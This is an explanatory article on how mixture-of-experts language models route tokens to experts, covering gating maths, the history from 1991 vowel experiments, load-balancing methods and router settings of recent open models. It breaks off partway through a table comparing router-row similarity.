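# How mixture-of-experts models route inputs, and whether their experts specialise by domain

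## What a mixture-of-experts model is and what its router decides

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any one piece of input. A small component called the router selects which experts to run. Several of the largest language models with published designs work this way. The design allows different inputs to pass through different weights, but it does not guarantee that experts specialise by subject, with one for medicine and another for law, as the name suggests.

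### From tokens to experts

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and represents each token with a list of numbers called the hidden state. This list is 7,168 numbers long in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a large Chinese model from 2026 whose weights anyone can download. The hidden state starts as an encoding of the token alone, and each layer of the model then alters it. The model uses the final version to compute a probability for every possible next token.

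Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the hidden state of "bank" differs between a passage about rivers and one about loans. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original width. In an ordinary, or dense, model, each layer has one feed-forward block, and every token goes through it.

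A mixture-of-experts layer puts many such blocks side by side. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, give the usual form. From the hidden state *x* the router computes one score per expert and converts the scores into weights. It then keeps only the *k* experts with the highest scores, a rule known as top-k. Those experts run, the rest do not, and the layer's output is

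$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where *T* is the set of selected experts, *E<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the output of expert *i*, and *p<sub>i</sub>(x)* is its weight.

Real layers add further steps. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Kimi K3's layer and presents a faster implementation of it. The router multiplies the 7,168-number hidden state by a matrix to get one score for each of 896 experts. It converts each score to a value between 0 and 1, adds a small correction specific to each expert, and selects the 16 experts with the highest results. Their weights are the converted scores without the correction, rescaled to sum to one. Another matrix compresses the hidden state to 3,584 numbers, which the 16 selected experts process. The layer adds up their weighted outputs, normalises the sum and expands it to full width. Two further experts, called shared experts, bypass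 the router and process the full hidden state of every token. The layer adds their output to the expanded result.

### Total and active parameters

The point of all this is to separate the size of a model from the cost of running it. Total parameters are all the weights a model contains. Active parameters are the weights that take part in processing a single token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of the former and 104 billion of the latter, about 3.7%. (The company's strongest open model, K3.1 Pro, is a version of K3 with more training on top, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.)

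The other 96% is in the experts. Each routed expert in K3 consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, about 33 million weights in total. There are 896 of these experts in each of the 92 layers that have experts, so together they hold about 2.7 trillion weights, nearly the whole model. The router has 6.4 million weights per layer, about 1/4,600 as many as the experts it chooses among.

Computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, so designers can enlarge a model without increasing the computation for each token. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 192 routed experts per layer and 519 billion parameters. Its successor, described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), has 256 experts and 688 billion parameters, but both models have 33 billion active parameters. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a model with 36 billion total and 4 billion active parameters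 scored within a few points of a dense 32-billion model on every benchmark. Because the two models are similar in total size, this comparison suggests that a mixture-of-experts model can roughly match a dense model's quality with a fraction of the computation, but it does not show that adding parameters has no drawbacks.

All of a model's experts have to be stored, including those a given token doesn't use, and at four bits per weight Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Experts also sit on different processors, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back, which takes time.

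Designers have nonetheless moved towards using more experts and running a smaller share of them. *MoRE* (2026) lists configurations for Mixtral 8x22B and Kimi K2 that show this change.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B (2024) | 8 | 2 | 141 billion | 39 billion | *MoRE* |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 384 | 8 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | *MoRE* |
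| A.X K1 (2026) | 192 | 8 | 519 billion | 33 billion | *A.X K1 Technical Report* |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 256 | 8 | 688 billion | 33 billion | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 896 | 16 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot AI |

The shift to many small experts was not an obvious choice in 2022. Fedus and colleagues observed then that the models that adapted best to new tasks had at most 64 large experts per layer, and that models with thousands of small experts lost more quality when the kind of text changed. The shift also makes it harder to think of experts as subject specialists, because one can imagine eight large experts each covering a broad subject more easily than 896 small ones in each of 92 layers.

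### Vowels, speakers and the first gates

The inventors of mixture-of-experts models wanted the experts to specialise. When one network learns several different subtasks, the weight changes that help with one interfere with the others, which slows learning. To avoid this, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues proposed in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991) a system of small networks and a gating network, an early router, that would find the subtasks by itself.

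Getting the experts to divide the work was difficult. Earlier systems blended the outputs of all experts and compared the blend with the right answer, so each expert learned to correct the errors the others left, and many experts ended up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues changed the rule so that each expert had to produce the whole answer alone. An expert that did better than the weighted average on a case then received more weight for that case, and one that did worse received less.

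"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" (1991) describes a test of a mixture of experts on four vowels, those of "heed", "hid", "hod" and "had", recorded from 75 speakers. The input was two numbers per recording, the first two resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, known as formants. In these two measurements, the vowels form two overlapping pairs. Each expert could draw only a straight line between classes, so no single expert could separate the vowels well. At first all the experts received equal weight and drifted towards the same poor compromise line, but then small differences between them grew. In one run with eight experts, one learned to tell "heed" from "hid", while two others shared the "hod" and "had" pair and together traced its slightly curved boundary.

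Mixtures of four or eight experts learned faster than single networks of comparable size, needing about 1,100 passes through the training data instead of 2,200 to 2,400. All the systems reached the same accuracy, 90% on new speakers. In every run, the gate used only two or three experts and gave the rest a weight of practically zero. This tendency to use few experts when left alone is a problem for a model with 896 of them.

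Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, then used ten vowels from the same kind of recordings and varied the gate's input. When the gate and experts both received only the formants, the experts divided the vowels by tongue position, and the four front vowels always went to a single expert. In another version, the experts still received the formants, but the gate received only a code identifying the speaker, which gave no information about sex or age. The experts then divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. In a typical run, one expert took 84% of the men and none of the children, and another took 87% of the children and none of the men. A third took 43% of the women, and most of the other women went to the first two experts.

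The system arrived at the categories of men, women and children without being told they were relevant, because speakers with similar voices are easier to classify together. It could do so only because the gate's input identified the speaker. Adding speaker identity cut the error rate on the training data from 13.9% to 4.6%. The recordings were the same in both cases, so describing what "the experts learned" means little without also describing the gate's input.

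These experts were complete small networks on a toy problem, and the idea stayed at that scale for some time. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the version that matters for language models in 2017. Fedus and colleagues recount that an earlier attempt to stack mixture layers inside a deep network ran every expert on every input, and so saved no computation. Shazeer's team ran only the top-k experts on each input. They placed the layer between two layers of a recurrent network, the standard language architecture before transformers, and built versions with up to 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters. Their models set a new best result in machine translation, although the largest version generalised worse than smaller ones. Later Google models moved the experts into the transformer's feed-forward block, where they remain.

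In 1991, experts were meant to keep subtasks apart, but since 2017 their main purpose has been to add parameters while keeping the computation per token fixed. For that purpose, the experts only need to differ in useful ways, even if no one can name the differences.

### What a designer has to settle

Every router embodies three choices, and they explain a good deal of the disagreement over what experts do.

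Models differ in what the router takes as input. In most language models it is the token's hidden state at that layer, which already carries context, so the two senses of "bank" can go to different experts. A router can also use a fixed lookup based only on the token's identity, which sends both senses to the same experts, or it can use a label on the document, such as its source. As in the vowel experiments, the router and the experts can receive different inputs. Kimi K3's router takes the full hidden state, while its routed experts take a compressed version.

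In the usual transformer design, the router chooses experts for each token independently, and this happens again at every layer that has experts. A passage of 1,000 tokens in Kimi K3 involves 92,000 routing decisions, each selecting 16 experts. Most tokens in a medical article are ordinary words and punctuation, so even an expert devoted entirely to drug names would process only a small part of it. The alternative is to route a whole sequence or document at once, which ties each expert to a kind of text. Fedus and colleagues describe an extreme form in which each expert is a complete language model trained independently on its own domain, and the designers then combine the models into one. Those experts specialise by domain because the designers assigned the domains, so finding that experts follow domains is informative only when the system could have divided the text differently.

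Routers also differ in how they are trained. A router may learn together with the experts from the model's own prediction error, as the 1991 gate did. It may instead come from clustering, where an algorithm groups similar representations and sends each input to the expert whose group centre, or centroid, is nearest. The clustering step itself does not check whether that expert predicts well. Fixed rules and human labels need no training. Designers nearly always add a mechanism that encourages the router to use all experts about equally, because a processor holding a rarely used expert sits idle while inputs queue at others. The correction that Kimi K3 adds to its router scores is one such mechanism.

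### Gates or clusters, specialists or not

Learned gates and clustering routers compute similar things, though much of the literature presents them as rival designs. A gate like Kimi K3's stores one vector per expert and multiplies it with the hidden state to get a score. A clustering router also stores one vector per expert, the centroid, and measures how near the hidden state is to it. Jacobs and colleagues made this connection from the start, presenting their method both as a modular supervised network and as a version of competitive learning, which is a way of clustering data. This leaves open the question of how much depends on where the stored vectors come from and how much on the comparison itself.

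The other question is whether the resulting experts are domain specialists. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) write in their survey, *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, that each expert can specialise "in a certain domain, linguistic pattern, or modality". This is fair as a statement of possibility, but an expert for law and an expert for closing brackets would both fit the description. The difference matters in practice. Engineers could hope to inspect, update or remove a model's legal knowledge by working on one module if a single expert held it. But if the experts divide the work by punctuation and word endings, removing one would damage legal text, recipes and program code alike.

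## Gated routing: a router trained by the model's prediction error

In gated routing, the router is a matrix of weights learned in the same way as the model's other weights. Training compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual token and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. No one labels the tokens by subject or marks the best expert for each. The way the router divides tokens among experts results from this error and from the measures that designers add to keep all experts in use.

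### From hidden state to weighted sum

The router matrix has one row per expert, and each row has as many entries as the hidden state. To compute an expert's router score, the router multiplies each entry of that expert's row by the matching entry of the hidden state and adds up the products. This can be written as *z<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* · *x*, where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score, *r<sub>i</sub>* the row and *x* the hidden state. The score is high when the hidden state points in roughly the same direction as the row.

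A toy layer has four experts and runs two of them per token. Its hidden state for the current token is the two-number vector (2, 1).

| Expert | Router row | Score | Softmax | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.638 | 0.731 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.235 | 0.269 |
| 3 | (0.3, −0.5) | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | 0.032 | 0 |

The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

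$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.11 and 0.37, which add up to 11.58, so expert 1 gets 7.39/11.58 = 0.638. Top-k then keeps experts 1 and 2, whose values sum to 0.873. Dividing both values by 0.873 renormalises them so that they sum to one. The layer's output is 0.731 *E*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + 0.269 *E*<sub>2</sub>(*x*), and experts 3 and 4 do not run.

The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all four scores would leave every weight the same. The larger final weight is about 2.72 times the smaller because their scores differ by 1.0 and *e* to the power 1.0 is about 2.72. Taking the softmax of the two chosen scores alone gives the same result, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models compute it that way.

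Some models replace the softmax with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns each score into a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In the toy layer it gives the chosen experts 0.881 and 0.731. These renormalise to 0.546 and 0.454, which are more even than the softmax weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on two of its large models, describes a change from the sigmoid to the square root of the softplus function, ln(1 + *e*<sup>*z*</sup>), which gives 1.46 and 1.15 before any renormalising. All these functions rise with the score, so they select the same experts from the same scores and differ only in the weights, unless the designer adds an offset for each expert, as in Kimi K3.

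Renormalising is optional too. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* that the Qwen3 models from Alibaba's Qwen team renormalise, while the earlier DeepSeekMoE, OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE use the softmax values as they are. Renormalising makes little difference in the toy layer, where it multiplies the weights by only 1.15, but it makes a large difference with hundreds of experts. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, measured the gate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs 8 of 256 experts per token. On average the top expert held 4.6% of the softmax total and the top eight together held 18.2%, so renormalising multiplied their weights by about 5.5.

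The rest of the model adapts to outputs of that strength during training. When Chen and Yao removed the renormalising step, the model's score fell by 27.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They also cut the number of experts per token from eight to four. With ordinary renormalising, this lowered the score by 4.65 points, because the four experts received the total weight previously split among eight, making the layer's output too strong. Dividing the weights by the total for the top 16 experts instead weakened the output and reduced the loss to 0.35 points.

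### How the error changes the router

Let *L* be the prediction loss, and let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the rate at which *L* would rise if the layer gave expert *i* slightly more weight. A negative *a<sub>i</sub>* means that more of this expert's output would improve the prediction. *a<sub>i</sub>* is the dot product of the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output and the expert's output *E<sub>i</sub>*(*x*).

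Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the renormalised weight of a chosen expert, and let *ā* be the average of the *a* values over the chosen experts, weighted by *w*. Raising one score increases that expert's weight and reduces the weights of the other chosen experts, because the weights must sum to one. Adding up these effects gives *w<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sub>i</sub>* − *ā*) for the effect of the score *z<sub>i</sub>* on the loss. The score is the row times the hidden state, so the chain rule contributes one more factor, *x*:

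$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = w_i\,(a_i - \bar{a})\,x \quad \text{for chosen experts,} \qquad 0 \quad \text{for all others}$$

Training moves each row a small step against this gradient. A chosen expert's row moves towards the token's hidden state if the expert did better than the weighted average of the chosen experts, and away from it if the expert did worse. This is close to the 1991 rule of Jacobs and colleagues, which gave more weight to an expert that beat the weighted average, but their rule compared all the experts rather than only the chosen ones.

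In the toy layer, suppose *a* is −1 for expert 1 and +1 for expert 2, so expert 1 is helping and expert 2 is hurting. The average *ā* is −0.462, and the factor in front of *x* is −0.393 for expert 1 and +0.393 for expert 2. With a step size of 0.1, expert 1's row changes from (1, 0) to (1.079, 0.039) and expert 2's from (0, 1) to (−0.079, 0.961). The rows of experts 3 and 4 do not change. For the same token, the scores would now be 2.20 and 0.80, and the weights 0.801 and 0.199.

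Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, derive the same direction for full-sized layers: the prediction loss moves a chosen expert's row along *x* and leaves the other rows unchanged. It also moves the input weights inside the chosen expert along *x*, which matters for comparing gates with clusters. Their formula for the size of the step counts only the effect of an expert's score on its own weight. Including the effect on the other chosen experts' weights, as above, changes the size and sometimes the sign, but the step is still along *x*. They note that AdamW, a common training algorithm, rescales each coordinate and carries over momentum from earlier steps, so a row can move even when its current gradient is zero.

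The rows of unchosen experts do receive a gradient if the layer uses the full softmax without renormalising, because their scores still appear in the denominator. For an unchosen expert *j*, the effect of its score on the loss is −*p<sub>j</sub>* times the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub>* over the chosen experts. When the chosen experts' combined output helps the prediction, the scores of all the unchosen experts go down, and when it hurts, they all go up. The sum contains only outputs of experts that ran, so expert 3's row would move the same way whether expert 3 was perfect for the token or useless.

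A sigmoid adds another factor to the gradient, 1 − σ(*z<sub>i</sub>*), where σ(*z<sub>i</sub>*) is the sigmoid value. This factor is close to zero when an expert has a high score, so the router's row for that expert hardly learns. DeepSeek's newer function, the square root of a softplus, avoids the problem. Raising a score from 5 to 6 increases it by 0.21, compared with 0.004 for a sigmoid.

### No signal from the experts that did not run

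Top-k either selects an expert or drops it entirely. With renormalised weights, expert 3's score could rise from 0.1 to 0.9 without changing the toy layer's output. Once the score passed 1.0, expert 3 would displace expert 2 and the output would jump. Below 1.0, the slope of the output with respect to that score is zero, and gradient-based training can use only the slope.

An untried expert can therefore be chosen only through changes that don't depend on how well it would handle the token. One such change is a fall in a chosen expert's score. If the toy layer processed the same token nine times, with the same step each time, expert 2's score would fall to 0.05, below expert 3's 0.1, and expert 3 would run for the first time. Other tokens may also change expert 3's row, or the hidden state may shift as earlier layers learn.

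This is awkward, because the choice of experts matters far more than their weights. Chen and Yao tested both on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, always running eight experts, and measured perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by 49.7% when they kept the router's choices but gave all eight experts equal weight. It rose by 310% when they drew the eight at random according to the router's own probabilities, and by 1,667% when they drew them with no regard to the router. The prediction error trains the router through the weights, and the router's main contribution is the choice. (The experiment does not show that the router's choices were the best available. After training, each expert has adapted to the tokens it usually receives, so any unfamiliar choice does damage.)

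The number of possible sets of experts also grows very fast. Li, Ma and colleagues compare two layers that each run an eighth of their experts. The layer that runs one of eight has eight possible sets, while the layer that runs eight of 64 has about 4.4 billion. Kimi K3, which runs 16 of 896, has about 7 × 10<sup>33</sup> possible sets in every layer, so no training run could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

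Li, Ma and colleagues argue that shared experts make the search harder still. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether two of the experts ran on every token. The shared experts came to dominate the layer's output. When routed experts were drawn at random from the router's probabilities, the output varied about ten times less in a model with shared experts than in one without, so the router had less information for distinguishing one choice from another. At all four sizes they trained, from 100 million to 2.4 billion parameters, raising the number of active experts from six to ten helped less when the model had shared experts. Perplexity improved by between 0.87 and 2.23 without shared experts. With them, it improved by 0.58 at one size and 0.29 at another, and got slightly worse at the other two. These models are about a thousandth of Kimi K3's size or smaller, so it is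 uncertain how far the result carries over.

### Why an early lead grows

At the start of training, the experts and their scores are random. By chance, some expert scores highest on many tokens. The prediction error trains only the experts that ran, so this expert improves on those tokens. As it improves, it tends to outperform the weighted average of the experts chosen with it, so its row in the router moves towards the hidden states of those tokens, and it scores higher on similar tokens.

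The experts that did not run remain close to random. If one of them runs later, the others will have had thousands of updates, so it will probably do worse than the average. The gradient then pushes its row away from the token, which can make the expert less likely to run again.

An expert's lead on one kind of token would be harmless, and even desirable, if it stayed there, but it can spread to other tokens. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, found that in gpt-oss-20b the hidden states of different tokens increasingly share a common direction in deeper layers. When an expert's row moves towards one token's hidden state, it also moves along this shared direction, so the expert's score rises for tokens it has never processed. A few experts can end up processing most of the tokens in this way.

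An expert that handles very different tokens fits each of them less well, so dividing them among experts would reduce the error. This creates some pressure to split the tokens, but the gradient can favour a split only if another expert is already running on some of those tokens and doing well on them.

In practice, routing tends to collapse onto a few experts. The 1991 vowel experiments ended with two or three of eight experts active. *RouterInterp* (2026), a study of what routers respond to, describes the same tendency in language models, which without intervention come to use a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Designers therefore add load balancing, which has side effects on what the router learns.

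Even with load balancing, the feedback loop between router and experts can make training unstable. DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden jumps in the loss while training their V4 models, and the jumps returned even after they went back to an earlier copy of the model. The jumps consistently came with extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. To break the loop, the engineers computed each step with the current weights but chose the experts using a slightly older copy of the model, a method they call anticipatory routing. This made training about 20% slower, so they used it only for a while after a jump. They do not have a full theoretical explanation of why it works.

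### Noise and single-expert routing

The first large gates tried other experts by adding noise. In 2017 Shazeer's team at Google used a rule they called noisy top-k gating. Each expert had a second learned row, *n<sub>i</sub>*, that set how much noise to add to its score:

$$\tilde{z}_i = r_i \cdot x + \varepsilon_i \,\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,n_i \cdot x}\right)$$

Here *ε<sub>i</sub>* is a fresh random number from the standard bell curve. The layer selected the top *k* noisy scores and took the softmax over those alone. Both sets of rows started at zero, so at first the noise alone decided the choice and the load was about even. With noise of size 1 in the toy layer, expert 3 would overtake expert 2 about one time in four, although its score before noise is lower by 0.9. Noise gives a neglected expert a chance to run and so receive a gradient. It did not prevent collapse, as the same team reported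 that their gates tended to settle on a few favoured experts, and they added penalties for uneven use.

Shazeer's team also thought that a router needed to choose at least two experts per token to learn. With only one chosen expert, the renormalised weight is always 1 and the weighted average is that expert's own value, so *a<sub>i</sub>* − *ā* in the gradient formula is zero and the router learns nothing.

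William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer avoided this problem in 2021 with the Switch Transformer, which ran one expert per token. They left out the renormalising step and multiplied the expert's output by its softmax value. In the toy layer, the output would be 0.638 *E*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), and the gradient for expert 1's row would be 0.231 *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*. The row then moves towards tokens on which more of the expert's output would help, without any comparison with another expert. Running one expert also reduced computation and traffic between processors, and they built a version with 1.6 trillion parameters. For exploration, they multiplied the router's input by random numbers close to 1.

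Newer designs have returned to using several experts per token, each much smaller, but exploration is still a problem. Li, Ma and colleagues note that drawing experts at random from the softmax probabilities is equivalent to adding a certain kind of noise to the scores, and that more exploration can make training less stable. Their method, MirrorMoE, instead reduces the number of choices. It mixes the softmax of the scores with a softmax of the negated scores, and selects experts from the mixture. Some of the selected experts then have very low scores, but the layer still weights them by the ordinary softmax, so they contribute almost nothing. In effect, the layer uses fewer experts on some tokens and has fewer combinations to search. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, this improved results by 0.67 points in pretraining and 1.64 points on later benchmarks.

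### Routers in current open models

According to Wang and colleagues, recent models share the basic design and differ mainly in the fraction of experts they run, the function that turns scores into weights, the use of shared experts, and whether they add noise before routing. The table gives all of these settings except noise for several open models.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Run per token | Score function | Shared experts |
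|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 128 | 4 | softmax, renormalised | none |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 256 | 6 | square root of softplus | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 384 | 6 | square root of softplus | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | 256 | 8 | softmax, renormalised | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (2026) | 512 | 10 | probably softmax | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 896 | 16 | sigmoid, renormalised | 2 |

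The DeepSeek figures come from the company's report, and the expert counts for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 come from Moonshot AI and Qwen, respectively. Li and colleagues describe the sigmoid in Kimi K3's layer in *GC-MoE K3*. The Qwen3.6 settings come from Chen and Yao, who also describe a softmax gate for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.8 builds on Qwen3.5's architecture, so it probably uses a softmax gate too. OpenAI published the expert counts for gpt-oss-120b with the model.

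All six models run between 1.6% and 3.1% of their routed experts on each token, but their use of shared experts varies more. A survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), notes that Qwen3-235B-A22B, from 2025, had none, on the reasoning that routed experts could learn common skills if their load was balanced over large enough batches of text. Qwen's 2026 models have a shared expert again. In Qwen3.6, a small learned gate scales that expert's output for each token, to between 0.15 and 0.18 of full strength on average and about 0.4 in the last layer.

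DeepSeek-V4 replaces the learned gate with a fixed formula in its first three layers, assigning each token to experts by the token's identity alone. These assignments never change during training, so an expert cannot attract more tokens by improving early, and the prediction error trains only the experts in these layers, not a router.

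## Load balancing and its effect on what the router learns

DeepSeek-V4 fixes expert assignments in only three layers. In its other layers, and in most other models, a learned router chooses the experts, and designers need a way to stop it from settling on a few of them. Uneven use leaves processors idle and experts undertrained. It can also make a processor that holds an overloaded expert run out of memory, as Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues point out in *BASE Layers* (2021).

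Early systems limited the effects of uneven load by capping the number of tokens each expert could process. If a layer runs two of four experts per token, each expert receives an average of 500 of every 1,000 tokens, and the cap might be 625. Tokens beyond the cap skip that expert. *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2022) found that some experts exceeded their capacity by 20% to 40%, so a significant portion of those experts' tokens went unprocessed. Newer "dropless" implementations process every token, even when that means waiting for overloaded experts. In preliminary experiments with 256 to 1,024 experts, *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that dropless and capped routing performed about equally well.

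### A penalty for uneven use

A cap does not make the router spread tokens out. The standard way to do that is an auxiliary loss, which training minimises together with the prediction loss. Its common form comes from *Switch Transformers* (2021):

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the batch's expert assignments that go to expert *i*, and *P<sub>i</sub>* is the average softmax probability the router gives expert *i* over all tokens in the batch.

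In a layer that runs one of four experts per token, the load-balancing loss is 4 × (4 × 0.0625) = 1 if each expert's share of the tokens and average router probability are both 0.25. If the shares and probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08. Training multiplies this loss by a small coefficient before adding it to the prediction loss. The Switch Transformer team tried coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the prediction loss.

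The formula includes the probabilities because the shares alone cannot train anything. As *Skywork-MoE* (2024) explains, a share is a count, and a count has no slope for training to follow. The probabilities do have a slope, so training lowers the probability of experts with large shares and raises that of experts with small ones. For a single token with hidden state *x*, in a batch of *B* tokens, the chain rule gives

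$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{balance}}}{\partial r_j} = \frac{N}{B}\,p_j\,(f_j - \bar{f})\,x, \qquad \bar{f} = \sum_i f_i\,p_i$$

where *f̄* is the average share, weighted by this token's own probabilities. The toy token from the previous section, with hidden state (2, 1), shows the effect if one expert already has 70% of the load.

| Expert | Share of load | Softmax for this token | *p<sub>j</sub>*(*f<sub>j</sub>* − *f̄*) | Row moves |
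|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.638 | +0.139 | away from the token |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.235 | −0.090 | towards the token |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.095 | −0.036 | towards the token |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.032 | −0.012 | towards the token |

With renormalised weights, the prediction loss changes only the router rows of experts that ran. The auxiliary loss changes all four rows on every token, unless the load is exactly even. The size of these auxiliary changes depends on each expert's load and the token's current routing probabilities, not on how well any expert would have handled the token.

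The gradients from a load-balancing loss can work against the prediction loss. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) call them interference gradients in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. They varied the balancing loss's coefficient between 0 and 0.01. Small values let the routing collapse, and large ones noticeably worsened the model's predictions.

Designers often add a second penalty, the z-loss, which Barret Zoph and colleagues at Google introduced with their ST-MoE models in 2022. It penalises large router scores rather than uneven use of experts. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all scores and squares the result. In the toy layer that gives (ln 11.58)² ≈ 6.0. Adding 5 to every score would leave the weights unchanged but raise the penalty to about 55, so the z-loss keeps scores from drifting upwards together.

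### Adjusting the choice without a penalty

Wang, Gao and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, proposed bias balancing as a way to avoid interference. The router adds an offset *b<sub>i</sub>* to each expert's converted score before choosing the top *k*. After each batch, the training program counts the tokens *c<sub>i</sub>* that each expert received, compares the count with the average *c̄*, and updates the offset:

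$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

An expert's offset falls by *u* when it is overloaded and rises by *u* when it is underloaded. The offset affects only which experts are chosen. Their weights still come from the original scores, and no gradient from balancing reaches the router.

With a sigmoid, the toy layer's scores become 0.881, 0.731, 0.525 and 0.269, so experts 1 and 2 run. Suppose expert 2 is overloaded and expert 3 underloaded in batch after batch. With *u* = 0.001, the value that worked best in the experiments, the gap between them narrows by 0.002 per batch, and expert 3 displaces expert 2 after 104 batches. Expert 3 then receives a weight based on its own score of 0.525, and the prediction error starts to train its row, so bias balancing also gives underused experts a chance to run and be trained.

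The method uses the previous batch's counts because counts from the current text would leak information about later tokens into the processing of earlier ones. A step of 0.0001 balanced the load too slowly early in training, and a step of 0.01 made the offsets fluctuate later.

The team trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion total parameters. With the auxiliary loss, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72% more tokens than an even share in the smaller model and 52% more in the larger. With bias balancing, the excess was 4% in both. Perplexity improved slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger. With a softmax in place of the sigmoid, perplexity barely improved (9.604 to 9.599), although the load was still far more even. The main benefit of bias balancing in these experiments was better balance without loss of quality.

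Both methods are in current use. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 uses an auxiliary loss, while DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL use bias balancing. Kimi K3's per-expert correction works the same way.

### Giving every expert the same number of tokens

Some methods assign the same number of tokens to every expert. In Expert Choice routing, which Zhou and colleagues proposed, each expert processes a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and an average of two experts per token, each expert takes exactly 500. Some tokens then get several experts and others none. Zhou and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because harder tokens could receive more computation. Their models reached the same perplexity as models that ran the top two experts for each token, in less than half the training steps.

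With Expert Choice, whether a token gets an expert depends on how its score compares with those of later tokens, which a language model is supposed to predict without seeing. Wang, Gao and colleagues calculated that with 16 experts, two per token on average, and nine expert layers, the pattern of assignments can carry more than 50 bits per token. About 15 bits are enough to identify the next token in their vocabulary of 32,000. They also trained a model with Expert Choice and ranked tokens within blocks of only 512. The training loss dropped abnormally, by about 10%, because the model was using the expert assignments to predict the next token. The drop disappeared when they shuffled the tokens before ranking.

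*Slicing and Dicing* rejects Expert Choice for this reason, and because it leaves some tokens without an expert. The leak matters less for diffusion language models, which refine all positions of a text together instead of generating it from left to right. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies Expert Choice to these models.

BASE layers, from Lewis and colleagues, assign each token to one expert and require every expert to receive the same number of tokens. An algorithm looks for the assignment with the highest total score that meets this condition. Suppose token A scores 5 with expert 1 and 4 with expert 2, while token B scores 3 and 0. Both score higher with expert 1. Sending A to expert 1 and B to expert 2 gives a total of 5, while the reverse gives 7. A therefore goes to expert 2, because its score drops by only 1, whereas B's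 would drop by 3. Balanced k-means, a clustering method, similarly limits the size of clusters.

BASE layers need no auxiliary loss, and for the same computing time they predicted about as well as a standard design that ran two experts per token. When the model is in use, balancing the assignment would leak information about later tokens, so each token goes to its highest-scoring expert. The load was then less even than in models with an auxiliary loss, but still reasonably balanced.

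### Router rows that point the same way

Because the auxiliary loss affects every row on every token, it could change what the rows represent. Ahrac and colleagues tested this by training two models from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens, one with bias balancing and the other with the auxiliary loss and the z-loss. Each model had 1 billion total parameters and used 6 of 64 routed experts per token in each of nine layers.

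They then measured the cosine similarity between the router rows of different experts, which is 1 for rows that point the same way and 0 for rows at right angles.

| Layer | Auxiliary loss and z-loss | Bias balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
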